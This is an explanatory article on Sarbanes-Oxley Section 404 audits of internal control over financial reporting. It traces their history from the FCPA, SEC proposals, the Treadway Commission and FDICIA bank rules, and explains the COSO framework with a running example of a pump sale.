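# Sarbanes-Oxley internal control audits and the COSO framework

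## What Section 404 requires and what an internal control audit is

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US federal law that regulates public companies' financial reporting and the accountants who audit it. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes a company uses to gain reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Management of nearly every public company must assess the company's ICFR each year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also examine ICFR and publish an opinion on it.

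That opinion accompanies an older kind of opinion, on the financial statements themselves. An audit of financial statements checks whether the figures for revenue, debt, inventory and the rest are right, within a tolerance. An audit of ICFR checks whether the company's own process for producing those figures would prevent a mistake or a lie, or catch it in time. One firm does both audits in a single engagement, called an integrated audit, and some of its tests serve both purposes.

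### One sale, from order to ledger

Suppose a manufacturer sells pumps on credit. On 28 December a salesperson who earns commission enters an order for $40,000. The customer might not exist, or might be close to bankruptcy, so an employee in the credit department, who earns no commission, has to approve the customer before the system releases the order. This step is a control, which means it prevents an error or fraud or detects it in time. It works by segregation of duties, meaning that no single person handles two conflicting parts of the process. *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, written in 2006 by a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator of auditors, describes the opposite case, in which one person takes the commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement and reconciles the bank account.

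The warehouse ships the pumps on 30 December. The risk at this step is timing, because a company short of its yearly target may bill for goods still on the shelf and count January's revenue in December. As a control, the billing system issues an invoice only when a shipping record matches the order. A clerk could also enter the wrong price, such as $400,000, or give a friend a discount, so the system takes prices from a master list that only two people, neither of them in sales, have the access rights to change.

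The invoice must now be recorded in the general ledger exactly once. It could go missing or post twice, so an accountant compares each day's invoices with that day's ledger entries and investigates any difference. At year-end, the finance chief compares December sales with the budget, asks about anything unusual, and reviews whether customers are likely to pay what they owe. When the customer pays in February, an employee could steal the money and hide the gap, so someone who never handles receipts compares the cash account with the bank's records. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, a policy group affiliated with the accounting profession, describes most of these types of control. It sorts them into preventive controls, such as the limits on access, and detective controls, such as the bank reconciliation.

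An auditor of the financial statements can test this sale without thinking much about these controls. She writes to the customer, asks whether it owed $40,000 on 31 December, and looks at the shipping papers. For the ICFR audit, she follows the order through the same documents and screens the employees used, asks at each point what could go wrong, and then tests whether the credit approval and the shipping match happen. The customer's letter confirming the debt is good evidence that the debt exists but poor evidence that the shipping match works, because perhaps nobody tried to bill for unshipped pumps that year.

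### Right figures from weak controls

Under the PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, a material weakness is the most serious of three grades of control failure. It exists when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would let through a material misstatement, meaning one large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A material weakness can therefore exist even when the financial statements contain no material misstatement, and one material weakness is enough to make ICFR ineffective.

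A weak process can still produce accurate statements. The company may have been lucky, or its staff may have been careful even though no control required it. The auditor may also have found errors and had management correct them before publication. According to the PCAOB guide, neither the company nor the auditor has to disclose such corrections. An investor who reads a clean audit report on the annual statements therefore cannot tell whether the accuracy came from the company or its auditor.

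Even if the annual figures end up right, a company's controls matter to anyone who wants to know more than last year's profit. Companies also publish quarterly reports, which are unaudited, so investors have to rely mostly on the company's own process for those figures. Before the Act, an auditor who found bad controls was expected to "audit around" them, as the guide puts it, with more testing or more persuasive evidence. The public did not learn of the flaw, and the company had little reason to fix it.

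Under AS 2201, the auditor also may not conclude that a control works just because she found no errors when testing the figures directly. She must test the control itself, and she must test the figures directly even if the controls look good. The results of each audit inform the other, so a misstatement she finds in the accounts may change her view of the controls.

### Enron and WorldCom

The Act was a response to accounting scandals. From 2001 on, financial reporting failures at large companies, including the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, led to corrected accounts and bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Congress began work on legislation early in 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy, but the effort then seemed to stall. According to the Congressional Research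 Service's *Corporate Accountability*, it revived because of the WorldCom scandal, which came out in late June. President Bush signed the Act on 30 July. An outside auditor had approved both companies' published financial statements, so Congress had reason to look beyond the statements to the people and processes that produced them.

### Who does what

Management designs and runs the controls, keeps evidence that they work, and assesses them once a year. The chief financial officer or chief accounting officer usually oversees this work day to day.

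The board's audit committee oversees management's reporting and hires the outside auditor. Section 301 of the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) makes the committee directly responsible for appointing the auditor, setting the fee the company pays it, overseeing its work and settling its disputes with management. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company and have no affiliation with it beyond their board seats. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

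Many companies also have internal auditors, employees who test controls during the year and report what they find to the audit committee. The outside auditor may use some of their work if they are competent and objective enough.

The outside auditor is an independent accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress barred the firm from keeping the client's books, designing its financial information systems or taking over its internal audit, because the firm would then be checking its own work. The lead partner must hand the client to another partner after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the preceding year. Even though the audit committee hires and pays the auditor, the auditor must judge, as part of the ICFR audit, whether the committee oversees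 financial reporting effectively. If the auditor concludes that it does not, the auditor must tell the full board in writing.

The Act created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes the standards they follow, inspects their work and disciplines them. It gets its funding largely from a fee on public companies in proportion to their market value, so it does not depend on an annual grant from Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, oversees the PCAOB, approves its standards and budget, and can remove its members. The SEC also writes the rules for management's own report. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC removed four of the five members and made deep cuts to board pay; the new chairman took his oath at the SEC in February 2026.

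### The duties in the statute

Four provisions carry the main duties. Two of them bind named executives personally, and the other two create the annual reports on ICFR.

| Provision | Who must act | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Each annual and quarterly report | Certify that they have reviewed the report; that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly; that they are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them; and that they have told the auditor and audit committee about serious control deficiencies and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls |
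| Section 404(a) | Management | Each annual report | Accept responsibility for adequate ICFR and assess its effectiveness as of the end of the fiscal year |
| Section 404(b) | Outside auditor | Each year, unless the company is exempt | Attest to management's assessment and report on it, in the same engagement as the financial statement audit |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Each periodic report that contains financial statements | Certify in writing that the report fully complies with the securities law on periodic reports and presents the company's finances fairly |

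Section 906 is the criminal provision, and it is part of the federal criminal code (vLex, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*). An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*).

The wording of Section 404(b) caused an early dispute over what the auditor must examine. Attestation is an independent accountant's formal report on whether something meets stated criteria, and the statute applies it to "the assessment made by the management". Under a narrow reading, the auditor only has to examine how management reached its conclusion. The PCAOB guide rejects that reading and cites Section 103 of the Act, which requires the auditor to report the scope and findings of her own testing of the controls and describe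 any material weakness. Today's standard explicitly requires the auditor to give her own opinion on whether ICFR is effective, using the same criteria as management, usually a framework from a private body called COSO.

Many companies are exempt from Section 404(b), and more may become exempt. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies whose publicly held shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of companies filing on domestic forms, which account for 6.5 percent of the total value of publicly held shares, would be exempt under the proposal, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

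### Reasonable assurance and materiality

No set of controls can rule out error. People get tired and make bad judgments, employees can collude, a chief executive can order a subordinate to ignore a rule, and at some point another check costs more than it is worth. The law therefore requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their ...".

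An ICFR audit involves reasonable assurance, a high but incomplete degree of confidence, in two ways. Effective controls give the company reasonable assurance that its statements are reliable, and the auditor seeks reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists. A later misstatement therefore does not by itself prove that a clean opinion was wrong. Similarly, an individual control can count as effective even if the auditor finds that it sometimes failed to operate as it should.

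Materiality limits how small a problem the auditor has to pursue in either audit. PCAOB standards require the auditor to plan the ICFR audit with the same materiality considerations as the audit of the annual financial statements. Materiality depends on the size and nature of the item, with no fixed percentage. According to the PCAOB guide, both companies and auditors had trouble applying the idea to controls in the first year.

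In the pump example, suppose the auditor treats $1 million as material. An error in the $40,000 sale would fall far below that amount, so this one invoice hardly matters in the audit of the statements. But every sale the company makes passes through the same shipping match. If the match does not work, the false revenue that could get through in a year may be many times $1 million, even if the true amount this year was zero. Evaluating a control failure takes more judgment than adding up errors the auditor has found, because she has to weigh what could have happened.

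### The "as of" date

The auditor's opinion on ICFR, like management's assessment, applies to the last day of the fiscal year, whereas the financial statements report profit for the whole year. The auditor still needs to see the controls operate long enough to judge them, but that can take much less than a year.

So a company can repair a control and get a clean opinion in the same year. If the pump maker had no working shipping match until it installed one in October, and the new control ran without trouble through December, the auditor could test the new control and leave the old one out of her opinion on ICFR. She would have to deal with the spring sales separately in the audit of the financial statements, because they went through the weak process and she can rely on a control there only for the period in which she has evidence that it worked. Because the opinion on ICFR applies as of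 year-end, companies have a strong reason to fix problems before then, but a clean opinion does not cover the controls in March.

Companies mostly close their annual books after the year has ended, so the auditor usually has to test the controls over that work in the new year. If she learns before signing her report that ICFR was materially deficient at year-end, she must give an adverse opinion. If she learns of a material problem that arose only after year-end, she describes it in an added paragraph. She gives no assurance about the future, and she must warn in her report that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

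### The forms an opinion can take

An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the auditor concluded that the company maintained effective ICFR "in all material respects" as of the date. An adverse opinion means she concluded that it did not, and she must give one if she finds any material weakness. If she could not do the necessary work, for instance because management refused to sign the written statements she must obtain, she must either withdraw or issue a disclaimer stating that she expresses no opinion.

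The standard does not let an auditor conclude that internal control is effective with exceptions. A company with one material weakness receives the same adverse opinion as a company with nine, so readers need the descriptions of the weaknesses to tell the two apart. The auditor also may not report that she did not find any deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, because she was not required to look for them.

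An auditor who disclaims an opinion gives her reasons, but she is not allowed to list the procedures she performed, because the list could make the report seem to give more assurance than it does. If she found a material weakness during her limited work, she must still describe it.

The auditor may give her opinions on ICFR and on the financial statements in one report or in two, and the opinions can differ. If her opinion on ICFR is adverse, she must disclose whether the weakness behind it affected her opinion on the statements. Often the statements still receive an unqualified opinion, because she tested the figures directly and found them right, or had management correct them first.

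## Internal control rules before 2002

Section 404 combined management's yearly report on its controls with an outside accountant's opinion. It built on an older duty to keep controls and on the accounting profession's criteria for judging them. Congress, the SEC and the profession had tried each of these elements during the previous twenty-five years, but only banks had been subject to all of them at once.

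### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977

In the mid-1970s, investigations that grew out of Watergate showed that hundreds of US companies had made questionable or illegal payments, many of them bribes to foreign officials. Companies had hidden the payments with false accounting entries or made them from funds that never appeared in their books. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which outlawed bribing foreign officials and regulated companies' bookkeeping.

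The accounting provisions apply to companies of any size whose securities trade in the United States. A company must keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things listed in the PCAOB guide: transactions follow management's authorization; the company records them well enough to prepare proper financial statements and keep track of its assets; only authorized people have access to those assets; and someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals, for instance by counting the pumps in the warehouse.

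These provisions were new to securities law, which had mostly dealt with what companies disclose and how their shares trade. Harold Williams, then chairman of the SEC, called them the only part of federal securities law to deal directly with other internal practices (Williams (1980), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams, Chairman*). He also thought they stated the obvious, since nobody can run a business of any size without reasonably accurate records.

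The words "reasonable assurances" let a company weigh the cost of a control against its benefit. Suppose a small firm has one bookkeeper, who both receives cash and reconciles the bank account. If a second bookkeeper would cost more than the errors and thefts she might prevent, the firm can legally choose not to hire one.

The FCPA did not require management to publish an assessment of the company's controls or the auditor to give an opinion on them. Williams conceded that companies had no tradition of evaluating their controls systematically, and that a system's adequacy would usually become a legal question only after the system had failed. He urged companies to document their controls, because a company with good records could show that a breakdown was an isolated lapse.

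Many companies evidently did little to meet the FCPA's internal control requirement. When Section 404 took effect in 2004, much of the first year's cost went into documenting controls and repairing flaws that had existed for years, according to the PCAOB guide, which calls this "deferred maintenance". The guide concludes that control had not been a high priority for companies or their auditors, despite the FCPA. The PCAOB is a regulator with a stake in the newer law, but the repairs are hard to explain if the FCPA requirement had been working well.

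### The SEC's proposal of 1979

On 30 April 1979 the SEC proposed adding a management statement on internal accounting control to the annual report to shareholders and to Form 10-K, the annual filing with the SEC. An independent accountant would have examined the statement and reported on it, according to the SEC's *News Digest* (1980). The proposal contained most of what became Section 404.

Critics noted that the proposed statement closely tracked the FCPA, so a manager who reported on the controls would in effect be reporting on whether the company had obeyed the law. Some suspected that the SEC wanted the statements in order to find violators. Critics also objected to the cost of the accountant's work (Akers, 1991, *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*). Williams denied that the agency was hunting for trivial bookkeeping errors. He said the aim was to make clear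 that management is responsible for the controls, and if companies could achieve that without mandatory reports, "so much the better". The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 1980 and planned to watch voluntary practice until the spring of 1982 before reconsidering.

Meanwhile, the accounting profession was preparing to offer voluntary opinions on internal control. The SEC staff memorandum *Reports by Accountants on Internal Accounting Control* (1979) describes a draft standard from the profession's Auditing Standards Board. Under the draft, a company could hire an accountant to state publicly whether its controls had any "material weaknesses" as of a specified date. A weakness was material if it left more than a relatively low risk that errors or irregularities of material size would occur and employees would not detect them in time. The wording of the risk is different in today's standard,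 but the opinion still applies as of a specified date and depends on whether a material weakness exists.

The draft left out the FCPA's weighing of costs and benefits, so a firm with one bookkeeper could comply with the Act and still have a material weakness if the sums were large enough. The board did not want accountants to have to judge whether management was right that fixing a weakness would cost too much. The SEC's staff did not strongly object, but they worried that companies would buy fewer voluntary opinions if the test was stricter than the law. The same concern applies to any voluntary scheme, since a company that expects a bad report can choose not to order one.

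The draft also barred accountants from publishing conclusions about controls based only on an ordinary audit of the financial statements. The amount of control testing varied widely between audits, and readers could not have told from a report how much the accountants had done.

### The Treadway Commission and the missing criteria

In June 1985 five private organizations set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, the former SEC commissioner James Treadway. The sponsors were the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the American Accounting Association, the Financial Executives Institute, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the National Association of Accountants. *The Treadway Commission Report*, a review written two years after the commission finished, traces the commission's origin to a series of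 spectacular failures, including those of the government bond dealers Drysdale and E.S.M. and the insurance group Baldwin-United.

The commission studied what causes fraudulent financial reporting and what might prevent it, and published its report in October 1987. It recommended that every public company include a management report in its annual report. It also called for common guidance on internal control, because people who agreed that a company should have good controls could still disagree about what those were.

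The SEC turned the first of these recommendations into a proposal in July 1988. The proposal would have required management to report on the effectiveness of its controls over financial reporting as of the end of the fiscal year, and on how it had responded to significant recommendations from its auditors. The chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accounting officer would have signed the report. The outside auditor would have had a much smaller role than in the 1979 proposal, only reading the report and noting any material inconsistency with the financial statements.

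Akers reviewed the comment letters from 115 respondents, about 40 percent of whom already published a management report on internal control. Respondents generally supported the idea, but about 80 percent of those who commented on the assessment of effectiveness opposed it, mainly because the SEC had not given definite criteria. These opponents predicted that management would either write boilerplate or mislead readers, who would not know which criteria it had used. One company might call its controls effective because they would catch any large error, and another because its staff followed the manual.

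Even more respondents, about 90 percent, opposed the disclosure about auditors' recommendations. They said that nobody had clearly defined a "significant" recommendation, and that publicity would discourage frank talk among management, the auditors and the audit committee. Most also thought the signatures unnecessary, since the same officers already signed Form 10-K. By January 1991 the SEC had still not issued final rules.

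The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand was by then working on a study that could address the lack of criteria. The study was called "Integrated Guidance on Internal Control", and a finance executives' research foundation sponsored it. In 1992, the five organizations behind the Treadway Commission published the result as *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*, under the name Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Most US companies still use a revised version of the framework.

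### Attestation at banks

Reporting on internal controls became mandatory for banks first. Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and pays when an insured bank fails, so it has reason to want early warning. The act's control provisions were meant to identify problems in financial management early, according to the FDIC's *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (2009).

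Management of a covered bank had to assess every year whether its ICFR was effective. Under the FDIC rule, an independent accountant had to "examine, attest to, and report separately on" management's assertion. The bank also needed an annual audit of its financial statements, an audit committee and an assessment of its compliance with certain laws. It sent its reports to the FDIC and its other supervisors, who also examine banks directly.

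Congress let the FDIC set the asset size at which these duties begin, with a minimum of $150 million. The FDIC has since raised the threshold for the control reports twice. The figures below come from *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, the FDIC final rule that made the latest change.

| Threshold set in | Assets at which the annual audit is required | Assets at which control reports are required | Institutions that owe control reports | Their share of industry assets |
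|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $500 million | $500 million | About 1,000 of 14,000 | 75% |
| 2005 | $500 million | $1 billion | About 600 of 8,900 | 86% |
| 2025, effective 1 January 2026 | $1 billion | $5 billion | About 7% | 89% |

The latest increase in the control threshold, from $1 billion to $5 billion, far exceeds inflation since 2005. The FDIC justified it by pointing out that banks have merged and grown, so a $5 billion threshold still covers about the same proportion of institutions as in 1993 and a larger share of the assets. More than 700 institutions no longer have to file the control reports. Many bankers had asked for $10 billion, but the agency refused to go higher because supervisors rely on banks' financial data and audits help find weaknesses in the controls behind that data. Some commenters opposed any increase, arguing that data from unaudited banks could become unreliable.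 Konopasek, of the consultancy CBIZ, argued that the process had given many banks benefits beyond financial reporting, such as standardized procedures and a better understanding of their own organization.

The thresholds will now rise with inflation, normally every two years. On 7 August 2026, the eCFR's *Scope and definitions*, the government's online text of the rule, still listed the audit threshold as $1 billion, subject to that indexing. Banks that are public companies, or subsidiaries of public companies, remain subject to Section 404 whatever the FDIC decides.

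### What researchers found at banks

The size thresholds let researchers compare banks that had to report on their controls with banks that did not. Altamuro and Beatty (2009), in *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?*, compared how the two groups' reporting changed between the seven years before FDICIA and the seven years after it. At the banks under the new rules, the loan-loss provision, which is the amount a bank charges against profit for loans it expects to go bad, became a better predictor of the loans the bank later wrote off. These banks' earnings also became more persistent and better at predicting cash flows, and the banks did less earnings management to show growth.

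These improvements were larger in the first three quarters of the year, when the figures depend more on the bank's own process, than in the fourth, when the auditor is present anyway. This pattern is consistent with the controls themselves having improved. The affected banks also became less conservative, probably because they stopped holding large extra reserves that no analysis of their loans supported. A supervisor who prefers larger reserves might consider that a loss, and Altamuro and Beatty accept that the judgment depends on how one defines quality.

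In a sample of 1,138 banks, Jin, Kanagaretnam and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking*, found that banks subject to the control requirements took less risk before the financial crisis and were less likely to fail during it. Jin, Kanagaretnam and Lobo (2013), in *Unintended consequences of the increased asset threshold for FDICIA internal controls*, studied banks that grew past $500 million in assets just after the FDIC raised the threshold to $1 billion, which exempted them from the requirements. They found that these banks had grown rapidly by taking on more risk.

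The banks that must comply are also bigger, though, and bigger banks differ from small ones in many ways that affect risk. Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, used confidential examination data and found another problem with the evidence from 2005. After the FDIC dropped the requirement for banks between $500 million and $1 billion, examiners spent about ten days longer on targeted examinations, which often deal with controls, and gave those banks worse ratings. The banks reported about 3 percent more non-accrual loans, meaning loans on which they no longer count interest as income, but loans that were simply past due did not change significantly. Apparently, borrowers were paying about as well as before and examiners had become stricter about how banks classified the loans. Stricter supervision may therefore explain at least part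 of the decline that earlier researchers had seen.

Gopalan and colleagues cannot tell whether the stricter examiners were also more accurate, and the financial crisis falls in the middle of the period they studied. Still, supervisors seem to have relied on the accountants' work, since they did more work themselves after it stopped.

Dahl and Jenson (2016), in *The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA*, tried to avoid the size problem with measures that apply equally to banks of all sizes. They used 45,633 yearly observations from 2005 to 2015 to test how well a bank's published statements predicted a later downgrade by its supervisors. Statements from banks under the FDICIA rules predicted downgrades better, though not uniformly across the years. The benefit was less apparent for banks subject only to Sarbanes-Oxley.

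Together, the studies provide fair evidence that the bank rules improved reporting, and weaker evidence that they made banks safer. They provide little evidence about the effect of the accountant's attestation alone, because banks above the threshold had to provide both the attestation and management's assessment, while banks below it had to provide neither. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of both requirements.

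### What Congress took and what it added

In 2002 Congress kept the FCPA's duty to maintain controls and added the public report that the SEC had twice failed to introduce. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the controls as of the end of the fiscal year, much as the 1988 proposal would have. Section 404(b), like the bank rule, requires the accountant to "attest to" and report on management's conclusion about its controls. Congress also revived the officers' signatures, which most respondents in 1988 had thought pointless, as personal certifications backed by criminal penalties. It left out the proposed disclosure of how management had responded to its auditors' recommendations.

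Bank attestations followed the accounting profession's own standards, but Congress required Section 404 attestations to follow standards that the PCAOB issues or adopts. Congress also required the attestation to be part of the same engagement as the financial statement audit. The report went to investors in general, who cannot send in examiners as a bank supervisor can.

In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress had abandoned a decade of measured reform in the panic after Enron. In the 1990s the SEC had campaigned against earnings manipulation, and the stock exchanges had begun to require independent and financially literate audit committees. But none of the reforms he lists required an ordinary public company to report on its controls, and the SEC had already waited more than twenty years for companies to do so voluntarily. His complaint that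 the new rules were the same for companies of every size is stronger. The FDIC's 1993 size threshold had exempted about thirteen of every fourteen institutions, yet its rules still covered three quarters of the industry's assets. Section 404, as Congress passed it, had no size threshold.

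## The COSO framework as the criteria for the audit

Section 404 requires management to state whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, but the Act does not define "effective." In an audit of financial statements, accounting principles serve as the criteria. They determine, for example, when the pump manufacturer may record a sale. No comparable rules specify how many people must approve an order or how often someone must check the bank account. Without agreed criteria, management can choose a definition of "effective" that its controls already meet.

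Critics had objected that the SEC's 1988 proposal lacked criteria for evaluating internal control, and the SEC nearly repeated the omission when it wrote the rules for Section 404. Its first draft took the definition of internal control from a standard for auditing financial statements. According to the final rule (SEC, 2003), 14 of the 25 commenters on the definition opposed it. Several complained that the standard gave management no way to decide whether its controls were effective. Everyone who answered the SEC's separate question about criteria wanted the rule to include some.

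### The SEC's tests for a framework

Under the final rule, management must use a recognized framework from a body that followed due process, which includes circulating the framework widely for public comment. A company therefore cannot write its own criteria. The framework must also be suitable, which means that it passes four tests:

- It must be free from bias. A checklist that a software vendor wrote so that every buyer of its product would pass could not qualify.
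- It must permit reasonably consistent measurements of a company's controls, both qualitative and quantitative. If the only criterion were that controls should be "good", each assessor would apply a private standard.
- It must be complete enough that it omits no factor that would change the conclusion. A framework that covered approvals and reconciliations but ignored the chief executive's power to override them would fail.
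- It must be relevant to ICFR. An excellent standard for the quality of pumps has no bearing on whether the company records its sales correctly.

These tests follow the accounting profession's standards for attestation. The SEC found that the COSO framework meets them but did not make it mandatory, because other countries had their own frameworks and someone in the United States might develop another. Management must name the framework it used and state whether ICFR is effective, not merely report that it has noticed nothing wrong.

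The PCAOB's AS 2201 states that the auditor should use the same framework as management. Because both apply the same criteria, any difference in their conclusions should come from different evidence or judgment.

The test for bias deserves a closer look in COSO's case because firms that earn fees from control audits had a large part in writing the criteria for them. The accounting firm PwC wrote the current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), with an advisory council that included partners from Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and Grant Thornton. Finance and audit managers from companies such as Pfizer and AT&T also sat on the council, and they had reason to resist expensive requirements. The SEC, the PCAOB and other agencies sent observers. No investors' organization appears among the members, although investors are the main readers of the reports.

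### What the framework covers

COSO defines internal control as a process that a company's board, managers and staff carry out to provide reasonable assurance that the company will achieve its objectives. COSO sorts these objectives into three kinds. At the pump manufacturer, shipping orders on time and at a profit is an operations objective, publishing accurate revenue figures is a reporting objective, and obeying factory safety law is a compliance objective.

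Section 404 covers only part of internal control as COSO defines it. The SEC limited ICFR to financial reporting and compliance with the laws that directly govern it. Some commenters wanted the definition to include risk management and corporate governance. The SEC refused because it read Section 404 as a law about financial reporting, because even the narrow version would be costly, and because accountants had traditionally not examined controls outside that area. A pump maker with very poor factory safety can therefore have effective ICFR.

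The boundary between operations and financial reporting can be hard to draw, as the protection of assets shows. The original 1992 framework treated protecting assets mainly as an operations matter. Suppose the pump maker has a fence around its warehouse. If thieves get in anyway, the yearly stock count will reveal the loss and the accounts will include it, so the annual figures do not depend on the fence. But the company may base its quarterly figures on running inventory records, without a count. A theft would then leave those records wrong, so the fence would also be a control over financial reporting.

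Some readers of the 1992 framework, including GAO, worried that management reports based on it would leave out asset controls that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act required. COSO defined those controls in a 1994 addendum. The SEC copied the definition almost word for word into its rule, so ICFR now includes controls that prevent or promptly detect unauthorized use of assets when the effect on the financial statements could be material.

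### Five components and seventeen principles

COSO divides internal control into five components. One is the control environment, which consists of the standards, structures and incentives that the board and top managers set. If the pump maker's chief executive pays large bonuses for December sales and mocks the credit department for slowing those sales, even a well-designed credit approval may become a formality.

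Risk assessment means working out what could prevent the company from reaching its objectives. If the company starts selling pumps with a three-year service contract, someone has to notice that it can no longer record the whole price as revenue on the day of shipment. Control activities are the specific steps that reduce these risks, such as the credit approval, the shipping match and the bank reconciliation.

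Information and communication covers the data these steps depend on and the instructions people receive. The billing clerks need accurate shipping records and need to know whom to tell when the records look wrong. Through monitoring activities, the company checks continuously or in separate reviews whether all five components work, and it reports any deficiencies to people who can correct them.

In 2013 COSO added 17 principles, which the table below gives in shortened form.

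| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Commitment to integrity and ethical values<br>2. A board that is independent of management and oversees internal control<br>3. Clear structures, reporting lines and authority<br>4. Commitment to attracting, developing and keeping competent people<br>5. Individual accountability for control duties |
| Risk assessment | 6. Objectives clear enough to reveal the risks to them<br>7. Identification and analysis of risks<br>8. Attention to possible fraud<br>9. Identification of changes that could significantly affect internal control |
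| Control activities | 10. Controls that reduce risks to acceptable levels<br>11. General controls over technology<br>12. Policies that set expectations and procedures that put them into action |
| Information and communication | 13. Relevant information of good quality<br>14. Internal communication of objectives and responsibilities<br>15. Communication with outsiders about matters that affect internal control |
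| Monitoring activities | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations of the components<br>17. Timely reporting of deficiencies to those who must correct them |

All 17 principles apply to each kind of objective, so an assessment under Section 404 covers all of them, but only as they affect financial reporting. For principle 4, the assessment considers mainly the skill of the accountants, because the skill of the welders hardly affects financial reporting.

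### Present, functioning and operating together

Under the framework, a system is effective only if each of the five components and each relevant principle is present and functioning, and the components operate together.

"Present" refers to design and implementation, and "functioning" refers to daily operation. A code of conduct that the company has adopted and distributed is evidence that principle 1 is present. Whether the principle is functioning depends on how management enforces the code, for example when the company's best salesperson breaks it.

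"Operating together" means that the components jointly reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. Suppose the finance department correctly identifies the accounting problem with service contracts, and the billing department follows its existing procedures. If nobody in finance tells billing about the new contracts, the company will still record the revenue too early, even though each department has done its own task.

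A company with what COSO calls a major deficiency in any component or relevant principle may not conclude that its internal control system is effective, even if the rest of the system is excellent. COSO lets regulators set their own criteria for judging deficiencies, and for ICFR the SEC chose the material weakness. An assessor therefore uses the framework to decide what to examine and the legal definition of a material weakness to decide whether a problem makes ICFR ineffective.

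### From a principle to a document

An auditor cannot test a principle directly. To make the principles easier to apply, the full framework lists points of focus under each principle, which describe typical features of a company that follows it. These points help with the assessment, but a company does not have to satisfy all of them.

Segregation of duties is a point of focus under principle 10, which calls for controls that reduce risks to acceptable levels. The pump maker applies it through its credit approval. For the $40,000 sale, the auditor could inspect three records:

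- the log of the order, to see who entered it, who approved it, and whether the approval came before the release;
- the list of access rights, to see whether any salesperson could have approved it;
- the credit file, to see what information the approver had about the customer.

A company with a single bookkeeper cannot separate the duties in this way. COSO expects management to choose an alternative control when segregation is impractical. The owner might open the bank statement herself each month and question unusual payments. The auditor would then ask for the statements, her notes and the answers she received. The two companies follow the same principle with different controls and evidence.

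Evidence is harder to find for the principles about directors and senior managers. Under Principle 2, for example, the auditor has to judge the board's oversight. Minutes can show that the committee met and discussed revenue for an hour, but they rarely show whether anyone understood the discussion or would have stood up to the chief executive. The Center for Audit Quality lists a code of conduct and ethics training as signs of a good control environment, but a company can buy both without changing how its managers behave. The center also mentions enforcement of the code and the actions of directors and senior managers, which are better evidence but take more work to establish.

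### The 2013 revision

COSO released its revised framework on 14 May 2013, with assessment templates and a collection of examples for financial reporting (Burns and Simer, 2013, *COSO enhances its Internal Control — Integrated Framework*). The revised framework kept the core definition, the five components and the reliance on management's judgment.

The main change was to make explicit the principles that, as the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) notes, were already implicit in the 1992 text. Under the new version, companies have to assess whether the 17 principles are present and functioning, according to Deloitte's *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"*. A company that used to write a few general paragraphs about risk assessment now has to assess separately whether it has considered fraud, which makes a gap there harder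 to hide in an overall judgment about the component.

COSO also widened the reporting category beyond published financial statements to include internal reports and nonfinancial ones. This does not change the scope of Section 404, because the SEC's definition of ICFR still covers only financial reporting. Other revisions took account of global markets, new technology, more complex regulation, and higher expectations for boards and fraud prevention.

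It is hard to tell how much the new version of the framework improved assessments. Deloitte notes that companies were adopting it while audit firms were responding to PCAOB inspectors' criticism of their control audits. If auditors asked for better evidence in those years, they may have been responding to the 17 principles, the inspectors, or both. A simple comparison of control reports before and after the change could not separate the two causes.

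COSO sells the full framework and gives away only an executive summary, as FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* reported. The SEC argued in 2003 that publicly available measures would improve the quality of control reports and make them easier to compare. An investor can read the 17 principles for free but has to pay for the detailed discussion that companies and auditors use.

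### Whether general principles can decide a case

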